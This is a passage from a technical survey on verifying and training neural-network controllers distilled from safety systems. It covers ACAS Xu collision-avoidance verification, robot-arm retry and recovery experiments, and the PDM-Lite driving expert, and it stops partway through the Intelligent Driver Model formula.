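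A closed-loop check can also show that a student is safe even if it differs from its teacher. Suppose a student always brakes when it is less than 11.5 metres from the wall, always drives when it is more than 12.5 metres away, and might do either in between. It starts braking at least 10.5 metres from the wall, so it stops in time.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. They divide the inputs into cells and use a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. Where a cell contains several advisories, they assume the worst one. To limit the resulting error, they split only the cells in which the network's advisory changes.

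Katz and colleagues also point out that ordinary reachability analysis ignores likelihood, so a one-in-a-billion collision makes a system "unsafe". They compute an upper bound on the probability instead. For a cell c that is not itself unsafe, the bound is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′ | c, a) × P(c′),

where A(c) is the set of actions the network could take in the cell and T is the probability of moving to cell c′. Unsafe cells have P = 1. The calculation repeats until the values settle.

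### A network inside a hybrid automaton

Verisig converts the network into a hybrid automaton, so tools built for hybrid automata can analyse the network and the machine together. The method suits networks whose neurons use the *sigmoid*, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Because the sigmoid's slope is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), a differential equation can represent each neuron.

Let s be an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1, and let g(s) = σ(sx). Then g starts at 0.5, changes at the rate

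dg/ds = x × g × (1 − g),

and arrives at σ(x) when s = 1. Each layer of the network becomes one mode, in which all its neurons evolve for one unit of artificial time. The guard for leaving the mode is s = 1. On leaving, a *reset* (a sudden change of variables during a jump) computes the weighted sums for the next layer and returns s to 0. The last mode holds the network's output, which goes to the automaton that describes the machine.

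Ivanov and colleagues used this method on a student network trained to imitate a model predictive controller. The network steers a simulated quadrotor drone along a planned path between obstacles. It has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. It takes the drone's position and velocity relative to the plan as input and picks one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust.

They divided a starting area 10 centimetres square into 16 smaller squares and proved that, from all 16, the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan for 30 steps, which is close enough to avoid every obstacle. Each proof took between 11 and 59 minutes. The student's discrete choices made verification harder, because the analysis has to follow every sequence of actions the network might choose, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

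The result shows that a distilled controller can have a formal guarantee. But the guarantee covers only 30 steps of normal flight, and the teacher had no monitor, so the result doesn't show whether distillation would preserve one. A proof about wind gusts or a failed motor would require a model that includes those events.

In a second case, a network trained by trial and error had to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Verisig proved that the network would score at least 90 points from every starting point outside one narrow strip. A run from the edge of that strip scored 88. Ivanov and colleagues think this is probably because few training runs began there. That would be the rarity problem again, but this time the failed proof showed where to collect more data.

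### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

The most studied example is the aircraft table for ACAS Xu. Its inputs are the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory, which is the only input that carries information from earlier decisions.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) replaced the table's 600 million numbers with a single network of 600,000 parameters. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. In one encounter, the table's advice came late and then switched direction, and the aircraft collided. The network alerted sooner in the same encounter, and the aircraft avoided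 a collision.

That network was about 50 times slower than the table, too slow for an aircraft that may have to track 30 intruders every second. In their 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one has to run for each state. The 1.5 million encounters that suggested the compression was safe had tested a different network from the 45 that researchers later set out to verify.

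The first set of 45 networks did worse than the table. In 10 million new encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.85 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with an updated version of the table. Julian and colleagues traced part of the loss to a rule about ending alerts. During an alert, if the two aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, the table lowers the score of "clear of conflict" so that the alert doesn't end too early. The rule, which works somewhat like a latch, applies in a narrow band of states with sharp edges, and the networks reproduced that band badly because they are smooth.

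Julian and colleagues removed the rule from the training data and instead applied it to the networks' output with a short formula. This reduced the figure to 1.56 in 10,000.

A second problem involved adjustments that designers make to the table's scores during operation, including one that discourages the system from weakening a strong turn too soon. The training loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the next best, so the adjustments no longer changed the networks' choice often enough. Training that accounted for the adjustments reduced the figure to 1.45 in 10,000, slightly better than the table. The final networks still reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

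Both repairs concern how long an alert lasts. The compression damaged the logic for staying in the fallback, and engineers restored part of it by keeping an explicit rule outside the network.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Good average results over millions of encounters do not rule out an encounter that always ends badly. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that no such encounter exists. They made the task as easy as they could for the networks by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft, or *ownship*, follows every advisory instantly and exactly. A collision occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

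Their method, *backreachability*, starts from collisions and works backwards. It analyses a *quantised* version of the system, which rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. One run of the network then settles its output for a whole grid cell, so the method never has to analyse the weights and works for networks of any size. The search has five steps:

1. Divide all the collision states into small sets by position, heading, speeds and most recent advisory.
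2. Take one set and run the motion of both aircraft backwards for one second under that advisory. For a fixed rate of turn this calculation is exact.
3. Find the grid cells that the resulting set touches. In each, run the networks that could have been in charge, and keep the cells where one of them really gives the advisory.
4. Go back another second from the cells that remain. If none remain, no encounter can lead to that set of collisions. If the search gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.
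5. Replay that start on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If they don't, make the grid finer and search again.

With a first grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, step 1 produced 1,267,200 sets. Bak and Tran never had to finish the list. On a large server, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. They describe four in detail:

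| Counterexample | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | 140 | 1,113 | Turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but too late |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | Turned a safe aircraft into the intruder's path |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | Kept turning right until the collision |
| Angle wrap | 111 | 390 | Switched from a left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

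The tail chase is the most troubling. Both aircraft are at the same height, and the intruder approaches from behind at almost ten times the ownship's speed. Based on their recorded starting positions and speeds, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. The networks give no advisory for the first seven seconds. They then command right turns for 54 seconds, turning the ownship almost 90 degrees, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

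For a safety system, this is worse than an ordinary false alarm because the fallback causes the collision. Engineers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce the total number of collisions in simulation. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

In the angle-wrap case, the intruder crossed the line directly behind the controlled aircraft 142 seconds into the encounter. A bearing on that line can be written as either −180 or +180 degrees, so the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other while the real situation barely changed. At the same moment, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the input jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Engineers could remove it by giving the network the intruder's position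 in Cartesian coordinates, as a related collision-avoidance system does.

#### A restricted proof

Most of the counterexamples involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship to 1,000–1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the quantised system safe for this range in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found the fast-ownship collision in the table, where the final separation was 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot limit.

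The proof does not extend to the original networks, which could give different outputs for inputs between grid points. To keep the guarantee, an aircraft would also have to round the network's inputs. Bak and Tran suggest that this could help with certification, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. The aircraft would still save memory because it would store only the network.

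#### How rarely random simulation finds the collisions

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two situations. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch averaged 17.07 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When vertical separation was changing, a batch averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million, so a single batch of the size used in 2016 would usually have contained no collisions.

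The simulations also missed entire ranges of speed at which collisions could occur. In 150 million same-height encounters, no collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, while backreachability found one at 390. In the other 150 million, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, while backreachability found one at 964. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

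### Whether compression caused the collisions

Bak and Tran do not report running their counterexamples on the original table, so some of the collisions may have come from the teacher rather than from compression.

The table was not perfect either. It had more near mid-air collisions than the single network in the 2016 simulations, though those included sensor noise. In the late-detection case, the networks turned the aircraft as soon as they were allowed to, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. A table with the same range might well have failed too. The network is more likely to be at fault in the angle-wrap case, because the problem seems to be how it receives the bearing, but only a replay could confirm that.

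It is also uncertain how far the result applies to the final 2018 networks, which have 45 neurons per layer rather than the 50 in the networks Bak and Tran analysed. Bak and Tran's model also takes each advisory directly from the networks, without the external rule against ending alerts early.

The missing comparison looks easy to run for anyone with access to the original table, because Bak and Tran publish the starting state of each of the four encounters to many decimal places. If the table avoided the tail chase when the encounters were replayed, that would be direct evidence that distillation lost a safeguard. For now, Bak and Tran have shown that networks copied from a safety system can steer an aircraft into a collision under ideal conditions, and that average simulation results did little to reveal this danger.

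### Vertical avoidance, with no time limit

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps. A proof for a system that may run indefinitely needs an *invariant*, here meaning a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves.

For the delivery robot driving at a wall, the invariant is that the robot can still stop in time. At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres to stop and covers 1 metre before the next reading, so it must brake unless the wall is at least 11 metres away. Any controller that follows this rule preserves the invariant at every reading and so never hits the wall. Verifying a student then only requires proving that it always brakes when the wall is less than 11 metres away. This proof examines only the network, but it gives a closed-loop guarantee because the 11-metre threshold already accounts for the robot's motion.

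*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turned this approach into a general method. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for proving statements about systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Engineers first use it to prove that a family of actions is safe. A program then extracts a formula defining which actions belong to the family in each state, and a verifier searches for any state within the invariant where the network violates the formula.

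They applied the method to networks that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. As in ACAS Xu, a different network takes over depending on the previous advisory. The analysis covered intruders in level flight and ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. It cleared two of the eight networks:

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions found | Hours of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
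| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
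| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

The two safe networks are the ones used after the mildest advisories. All six that take over once the aircraft is already climbing or descending to avoid a collision can give an unsafe advisory. In one counterexample, the pilot has correctly been told to climb, but the network then commands a descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

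The counts of unsafe regions don't show how large the regions are or how often real flights enter them. The two proofs are also narrower than the table may suggest. When Teuber and colleagues allowed intruders to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for those two networks too.

Here, too, the fault may lie partly in the original design, since a network can faithfully copy an unsafe teacher. Teuber and colleagues cite earlier work that found the original proposal for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, to be unsafe.

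The case also shows that over-approximation can make a safe network appear unsafe. For the "do not climb" network, approximate analysis alone produced false counterexamples, and the proof succeeded only after an exact check eliminated them. Without that check, an engineer would have rejected a network that was safe within the tested conditions.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) extends the method to a car in a single highway lane with another car ahead or behind. Its safety proof holds for a trip of any length and allows reaction time and braking force to vary. The paper also reports many counterexamples for two networks that had learned to drive by trial and error.

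They attribute many of the difficulties to a mismatch between the written specification of the task and the simulator in which the networks had trained. The same mismatch could affect a distilled student. If the teacher was recorded in a simulator whose brakes work differently from those in the proof, the student may copy its teacher perfectly and still fail verification. It is more dangerous for a student to pass verification when the proof models the real car's brakes incorrectly, because the proof then gives little assurance about how the car will behave.

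### Training a student that is easier to verify

Verification can also be a reason to distil. *Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) started with two existing controllers for each of three simulated systems. A learned component combined their commands, with weights that depended on the state. The mixture kept the system safe more often than either controller alone, but available tools could not verify it, so Wang and colleagues distilled it into a single network.

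The student was trained in two ways that were meant to make it smooth. Training sometimes altered its inputs in the direction that would cause the largest error, while still requiring it to output the teacher's command for the unaltered input. Training also penalised large weights. Both measures reduce the network's steepest slope, which makes it easier to approximate closely with simple functions.

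For a simulated oscillator, this reduced the bound on the slope from 20.5 in an ordinary student to 7.6 in a smooth one. Computing a set of states that the system never leaves took 32 minutes instead of about 11 hours. In a second system, the verifier ran out of usable memory after 12 steps with the ordinary student, but within minutes it proved the smooth student safe for all 15 steps of the test. The smooth students performed about as well as the ordinary ones, staying safe in 98.6–99% of runs from 500 random starting states, compared with 97.6–99%.

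These teachers had no monitors or fallbacks, and this kind of training discourages the abrupt change of command that a monitor makes at its guard. Wang and colleagues' approach is therefore most promising for the continuous part of a controller, such as steering. If engineers used it on the whole delivery robot, they might get a student that is easy to check formally but turns out to be unsafe near the guard.

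### Repairing a controller that fails

Until recently, when a proof failed, engineers had a counterexample but no safe way to use it. Retraining the network on the counterexample may fix that case but cause a failure elsewhere. Blocking the last action before a collision is often too late, because a car that is already going too fast will crash even if it brakes.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses a failed proof to decide what to change. It works on networks that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells and give one action for each cell. ReachECO runs a reachability analysis forward until some set of states could become unsafe. It then looks for a different action that avoids the danger for every possible next state in the computed set. If there is none, it goes back one step and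 tries again.

Fixes for different failures can conflict because each cell can have only one action. A solver therefore looks for a combination of changes that fixes all the failures and stays close to the original controller. The resulting patch is small and leaves the controller's behavior in every other cell unchanged.

Kresse and colleagues proved that the method always stops and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. The method may stop without finding a repair, but if it searches every possible action, it finds a repair whenever one exists within the limits of its over-approximation.

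In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them for unlimited time. When given in advance the states from which a crash was unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the controller's behaviour. Retraining the same type of controller on failures that a verifier found also produced a certificate but took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the behaviour.

Another of their tests shows why simulation runs without violations are weak evidence of safety. A controller for a simulated car completed 1,000 random runs without a safety violation, but the analysis found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the possible violation was real but rare or a false alarm caused by over-approximation.

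All these controllers learned by trial and error instead of copying a teacher. The method doesn't depend on this, so it should also work on a distilled student of the right type. The repair would make the student safe by the standard in the model, but it would not necessarily restore the teacher's way of handling the fault.

### How large a system can be

All the guarantees in these studies are for small networks with few inputs. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each. Teuber and colleagues verified networks of up to 270 neurons, which they described in 2024 as the state of the art for properties that cover a network's full range of inputs. Some tools can verify networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they show only that tiny changes to one particular input do not change the output.

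The number of inputs limits verification more than the number of neurons does. Bak and Tran's method can handle a network of any size, but it must run the network once for every grid cell it visits. With ten values for each input, five inputs give 100,000 cells and 20 inputs give 10²⁰. A camera image of 64 by 64 pixels, each either on or off, has about 10¹²³³ possible values. Kresse and colleagues also tested only systems with few dimensions, and they call scaling to more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

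Memory makes a student network harder to verify because everything it stores is part of its state. A counter and a latch add only eight combinations, but a network with learned memory may store hundreds of continuous numbers.

Engineers can therefore hope to verify a student with little or no memory whose inputs are a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed. A student that works from camera images, like the robot arm that learned to retry, is far beyond these methods, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

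## Robot-arm experiments: copying a teacher that checks and retries

A robot arm that misses an object can often try again, so retrying is one of the easiest recoveries to study. Ha and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a student keeps its teacher's retrying behavior. They trained one student on a teacher that retried and another on the same teacher with retrying switched off, then compared the two students on 18 simulated tasks.

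### The teacher and its two students

The teacher uses a language model, GPT-3, to split each task into steps. To post a parcel, for example, the arm has to open a mailbox, put the parcel in, close the lid and raise the flag. For each step, ordinary robotics software picks a feasible grasp at random and plans a path for the arm. GPT-3 also writes a short program to check whether the step has worked, for example by testing whether the flag is up. If the check fails, the teacher tries again with new random choices, starting from wherever the failed attempt left the objects. It stops when the check passes, time runs out or an object falls on the floor.

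The students have no access to this check or to the simulator's data. Ha and colleagues trained them only on successful runs and scored them with hand-written success tests instead of GPT-3's.

The results below are success rates in percent, over 200 trials in most cases:

| Domain | Teacher without retries | Teacher with retries | Student of teacher without retries | Student of teacher with retries |
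|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a toy bus on a block | 5.5 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 79.0 |
| Launch a block with a catapult | 2.5 | 7.3 | 38.5 | 58.3 |
| Move a toy to another bin | 35.0 | 82.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 |
| Post a parcel | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 1.3 | 31.8 | 22.7 | 55.8 |
| Average | 8.8 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 |

The student of the retrying teacher succeeded about twice as often as the other student, but retrying doesn't explain the whole gap. The catapult task has a 60-second limit, which leaves no time for a second attempt, yet the retrying teacher's student scored 20 points higher. In the mailbox task, the teacher without retries never succeeded, so its student probably had few or no successful runs to copy. Without those two domains, the retrying teacher's student averages 72% and the other student 41%. Some of this remaining gap may come from harder training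 examples, because a teacher that retries eventually succeeds in scenes that a single attempt would rarely solve.

The clearest sign of retrying comes from the bus task, which has a generous 100-second limit. In Ha and colleagues' plot of success against time, the retrying teacher's student kept gaining successes as it tried new grasps and placements, while the policies without retries levelled off after their first attempts.

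### Why the recoveries stayed in the data

Ha and colleagues discarded failed runs before training, but they judged each run by how it ended, so the recoveries stayed in the data. If the arm misses twice and then succeeds, the run counts as a success, and the training data include both misses and what the arm did after them. If they had judged each attempt separately, they would have kept only the third.

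The filter also helps explain how the student outperformed its teacher, 67.0% to 33.8%. The student never trained on runs in which the teacher kept failing until time ran out.

The same filter would be dangerous for the delivery robot. If engineers kept only the runs that reached the destination, they would throw away every run that ended in Hold. The remaining data would contain stops followed by a reset, but no cases where the robot was right to stay stopped until the end. Ha and colleagues' data have a similar gap. A run ends when an object falls on the floor and counts as a failure, so the student gets examples of trying again but none of giving up.

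The variation between retries also mattered. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *RaC* for teaching robots to retry because the chance of never succeeding falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But if the arm repeats the same bad grasp on an object that hasn't moved, the fifth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

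The teacher varied its attempts by making new random choices. The student could vary its attempts too because it was a *diffusion policy*, a network that refines random noise into an action, so the same image can lead to different grasps. On the bus task, a version that always gave the same action for the same input succeeded in 35.5% of trials, compared with 79.0% for the diffusion policy. Varied retries are only part of the reason for the gap, because training on squared error also averages several good grasps into one that may not be good.

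### Retrying without reporting a failure

Ha and colleagues' student repeats failed attempts, but it has no output that reports a failure, and it may not need to detect failures in order to retry. If a toy is still in the wrong bin, the right action is to pick it up, whether or not the arm has already tried. A student that has learned only this rule will retry after every miss without distinguishing a second attempt from a first.

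A success rate therefore measures detection only indirectly. This hardly matters in the toy task, but an operator would want to know if an arm had missed the same object 20 times. A system that should behave differently after repeated failures also needs to count them, as the delivery robot's monitor counts bad readings.

The failures in this experiment were also easy to see. Most were missed grasps or bad placements, which show up in a camera image and usually leave the object within reach. Ha and colleagues injected no sensor or hardware faults, and they didn't report what share of failed attempts the student recovered from or how quickly it responded. Their result is strong evidence that a student can learn to carry out a recovery, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to detect faults that don't show up in camera images.

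### Starting in the middle of a mistake

Most robot-arm policies learn from recordings of people operating the arm by remote control, and these recordings contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. They also note that the best policies trained to hang a T-shirt on a hanger succeed only about 75% of the time, even with more than 5,000 demonstrations.

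Many recent policies of this sort are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In RoboRecover, Li and colleagues measured how well such models, and some built on video prediction, continue a task after a mistake.

Three annotators watched each run that went off course and marked the point after which it did not recover on its own. In each test, the simulator replays the recorded actions up to that point, and then the policy being tested takes over with the original instruction. Li and colleagues rejected a scenario if the replay put the gripper or an object 2 millimetres or more from its original position. Every policy therefore faces the same mistakes. Comparing ordinary runs would be less fair, because a better policy makes fewer mistakes and those it makes may be harder to repair.

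The benchmark has 2,000 scenarios, of which 400 are for testing, split equally between two simulated platforms. On LIBERO, six policies completed 85–99% of normal runs but recovered in only 38–64% of the test scenarios. On the two-armed platform RoboTwin, the ranges were 35–84% for normal runs and 33–60% for recovery.

Li and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by what had gone wrong and which stage of the task the arm had to resume. In the group closest to Ha and colleagues' missed grasps, the arm has lost its grip or earlier progress and must approach the object again. Recovery rates in this group ranged from 30% to 77% on LIBERO and from 16% to 63% on RoboTwin. The policy π0.5 recovered in 77% of these cases on LIBERO but only 20% on RoboTwin.

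A policy can be good at one kind of recovery and poor at another that looks similar. On RoboTwin, the policy LingBot-VA recovered from a badly positioned arm in 86% of scenarios when it had to approach an object, but in only 22% when it had to place one. On LIBERO, four of the six policies did worst when earlier contact had changed the scene and the arm had to start its approach again. Repeating the original plan is less likely to work in those scenarios because the objects have moved. Some of these results come from only about 20 scenarios, so small differences between them mean little.

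#### Adding a monitor to π0.5

Li and colleagues then tested two ways to help π0.5 recover on LIBERO. *Reversion* rewinds the run 30 steps and lets π0.5 continue from there. *Correction* hands control for 30 steps to a second controller, which they trained on successful recoveries by other policies. They tried each method at the marked point and at a moment chosen by a monitor, a separate vision model trained to distinguish images from before and after a deviation.

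| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 64.4% |
| Reversion at the marked point | 74.0% |
| Reversion when the monitor fires | 77.0% |
| Correction at the marked point | 71.2% |
| Correction when the monitor fires | 75.5% |

Both methods helped, and letting the monitor choose when to intervene added another 3–4 points. Going back 30 steps in a simulator can undo what the arm has done, but a knocked-over cup stays down when a real robot returns to an earlier position. The gain from correction is more likely to carry over to real robots, because correction starts from the state the mistake left.

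The monitor would also need to be much more accurate. In validation, the RoboTwin version wrongly flagged about 13% of images from before the deviation, and a single flag triggers an intervention. If those errors were independent, the monitor would raise a false alarm after about eight checks of a normal run, on average. The intervention tests didn't measure the effect of false alarms because every trial started after something had already gone wrong. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) also keeps recovery outside the policy, but it detects failures from the policy's internal signals.

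### Carrying on after a missed grasp

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) measured recovery on a cheap real arm. They trained four policies on the same 100 human demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as moving a pen or packing snacks into a box. Each policy then attempted each task 20 times, making 320 trials in total.

| Policy | Trials completed | Successful recoveries | Recovery rate | Failed trials with a state mismatch |
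|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.75% | 2 of 31 | 6.45% | 98.11% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 1 of 31 | 3.23% | 70.37% |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 8 of 39 | 20.51% | 61.54% |
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 8 of 26 | 30.77% | 45.71% |

In a *state mismatch*, the policy continues as if a failed step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to where it should put the pen down. Counting these errors comes closer to measuring failure detection than a success rate does. Nearly all of ACT's failed trials included a state mismatch, compared with fewer than half of π0.5's.

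The recovery rates are imprecise. π0.5 recovered in 8 of 26 opportunities, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 50%. Yu and Qiu define a recovery opportunity as any failure event, but ACT failed 53 trials and has only 31 opportunities, so the count must leave out some failures.

*FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why policies carry on after a missed grasp. In successful demonstrations, the arm's position always matches the progress of the task. Whenever the arm is above the box, it is holding the snack. A student can therefore learn to judge progress from its arm's position instead of looking at the object. After a miss, the arm still moves to the box, where its position indicates that the next step is to let go. This shortcut, like the delivery robot's rule of repeating its last command, fits every recording of success.

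### Adding recoveries on purpose

To break this link, Zhao and colleagues inserted random arm movements between the steps of each demonstration, followed by a movement back to the start of the next step. They trained the student on the return movements and the steps that followed, but not on the random movements. This turned ten human demonstrations of each task into 500.

These retry examples show the arm taking the right next step from many different positions, so the student can no longer tell from the arm's position how far the task has progressed. The examples don't need to include a failed grasp. This suggests that a student can learn to retry from recordings that contain no failures, as long as they cover the situations a failure would lead to.

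Some failures disturb the objects, for instance by tipping over a coffee pod or jamming it in the machine. Zhao and colleagues collected separate demonstrations of fixing these problems. A language model that can interpret images monitors the arm as it works, switches it to the relevant repair skill, and then returns it to the main task.

Across nine simulated tasks, the full system succeeded in 84.0% of trials, compared with 72.2% for π0.5, the model it builds on. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately on two versions each of a coffee task and an assembly task:

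| System | Average success on the four versions |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60.5% |
| With retry data only | 70.0% |
| With retry data, repair skills and the monitor | 73.5% |
| The same, with a person choosing the repairs | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement over π0.5 came from the retry data, which needs no monitor during operation. The last row suggests that a better monitor would help too. Some repairs were also unreliable. The arm reset the coffee machine's lid in 84% of trials but the pod in only 24%.

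On a real arm, the full system completed 75.0% of block-stacking trials and 55.0% of insertion trials, compared with 62.5% and 45.0% for π0.5. Each task had 40 trials, so the full system succeeded only five more times in stacking and four more times in insertion. The supplement to *FLARE* (2026) excludes situations that the robot can't repair, such as an object on the floor. As in Ha and colleagues' work, the student therefore has no examples of when to stop trying.

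In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) caused failures in simulation by holding the gripper open for about a second just as it was about to grasp. When trained only on successful demonstrations, π0.5 completed 15.0% of disturbed runs in tidy scenes and 15.4% in randomly varied ones. A version also trained on failures and recoveries completed 37.0% and 43.0%.

In tidy scenes, most of the success-only policy's score came from opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, two tasks that don't involve carrying anything. On the other eight tasks, it averaged 3.5%, compared with 25% for the recovery-trained version. Liufu and colleagues describe 50 runs per task, but all 20 results for the recovery-trained version are multiples of 10%, so that version may have had fewer runs.

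#### When recordings of recovery make a student worse

Adding recoveries carelessly can do harm. Liufu and colleagues compared several ways of using them on a real towel-folding task, with ten trials for each result. In half of the tests, a person disturbed the robot, for example by moving the towel.

| Training data | Undisturbed trials | Disturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 40% | 20% |
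| Successes and complete recordings of failure and recovery | 0% | Not tested |
| Successes and the recovery part only | 40% | 20% |
| Four times the recovery data, without quality labels | 20% | 20% |
| Four times the recovery data, with quality labels | 70% | 70% |

The labels give high values to successful and corrective movements and low values to the movements that led to the failure. In operation, the student has no failure detector and always receives the highest value as an input, so it should produce movements like those given that value in training.

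The 0% result seems to conflict with Ha and colleagues' success, since their student also trained on complete recordings that included failed attempts. A likely reason is that their teacher was always trying to succeed, so a missed grasp in their data is an ordinary attempt that went slightly wrong, and copying it does little damage. In the towel recordings, operators deliberately drove the robot into trouble, so a student that copies the whole recording also learns to cause it.

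When an engineer injects faults into a teacher, the type of fault determines which commands the student can safely copy. If the engineer covers the delivery robot's sensor, the teacher's commands are still a correct response to an external fault, so the student can safely copy the whole recording. If the engineer makes the teacher steer off course to record how it recovers, the commands that steered it off course have to be left out of the training data or marked as bad.

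### Data or model size

The best-controlled comparison suggests that recovery depends on the training data. Ha et al. trained two students with the same network design but different teachers, only one of which retried. Each student had 108 million parameters, which is small for a robot policy in 2026, so learning to retry does not seem to require a large model. Zhao et al. and Liufu et al. also improved recovery in the same model, π0.5, by changing its training data. In Liufu et al.'s tests on two real tasks, success under disturbance rose from 30% to 65% when they doubled the amount of recovery data, and to 75% when they doubled it again.

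Yet Yu and Qiu's four policies learned from the same task demonstrations and recovered at rates from 3% to 31%, so something besides the demonstrations also affects recovery. The policies differ in size, design and earlier training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Li and colleagues' results give no simple ranking either. On RoboTwin, SmolVLA and π0.5 recovered equally often, at about 33%, although π0.5 did far better than SmolVLA on the cheap arm. Fast-WAM, which had no earlier training on robot data, came second on LIBERO with 54%.

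The apparent advantage of large models may come partly from their training data. They often train on very large sets of recordings, and even at DROID's rate of 3.68%, 100,000 episodes would contain several thousand recoveries.

None of these studies varied model size while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would train small and large versions of one network on the same recordings, once with the retries included and once without. The evidence so far suggests that recoveries in the data can be enough to teach a student to retry after visible mistakes. We don't yet know whether a larger model could learn to retry without seeing recoveries in its data.

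## Driving experiments: copying a rule-based expert that brakes for hazards

A car that brakes a second too late may not get another chance, unlike a robot arm that misses its grasp. Driving experiments therefore put more weight on noticing a hazard and switching to the fallback in time. PDM-Lite, a popular teacher in these experiments, is a hand-written driving policy for the CARLA simulator that stops the car whenever it forecasts a collision.

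### How PDM-Lite decides to brake

Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *DriveLM*, built PDM-Lite to handle all 38 traffic situations in a CARLA driving challenge, such as a parked car's door opening into the lane. It works in six stages:

1. Plan a path through the town using the simulator's detailed road map.
2. Forecast where the road users within 50 metres will be over the next 2 seconds, in steps of a twentieth of a second. The forecast assumes that they keep their current steering, throttle and braking.
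3. Propose a target speed. A car-following formula gives a speed for every vehicle, pedestrian, stop sign and non-green traffic light on the path ahead, and PDM-Lite takes the lowest.
4. Simulate the car's own motion for 2 seconds at the proposed speed.
5. Compare that simulation with the forecast. If the car's outline would overlap another vehicle's, reject the proposal and set the target speed to zero. This check ignores the vehicle directly ahead, which stage 3 already covers, and rear-end collisions.
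6. Turn the path and the target speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The formula in stage 3 is the Intelligent Driver Model. For a car at speed v with a gap s to whatever is ahead, it sets the acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

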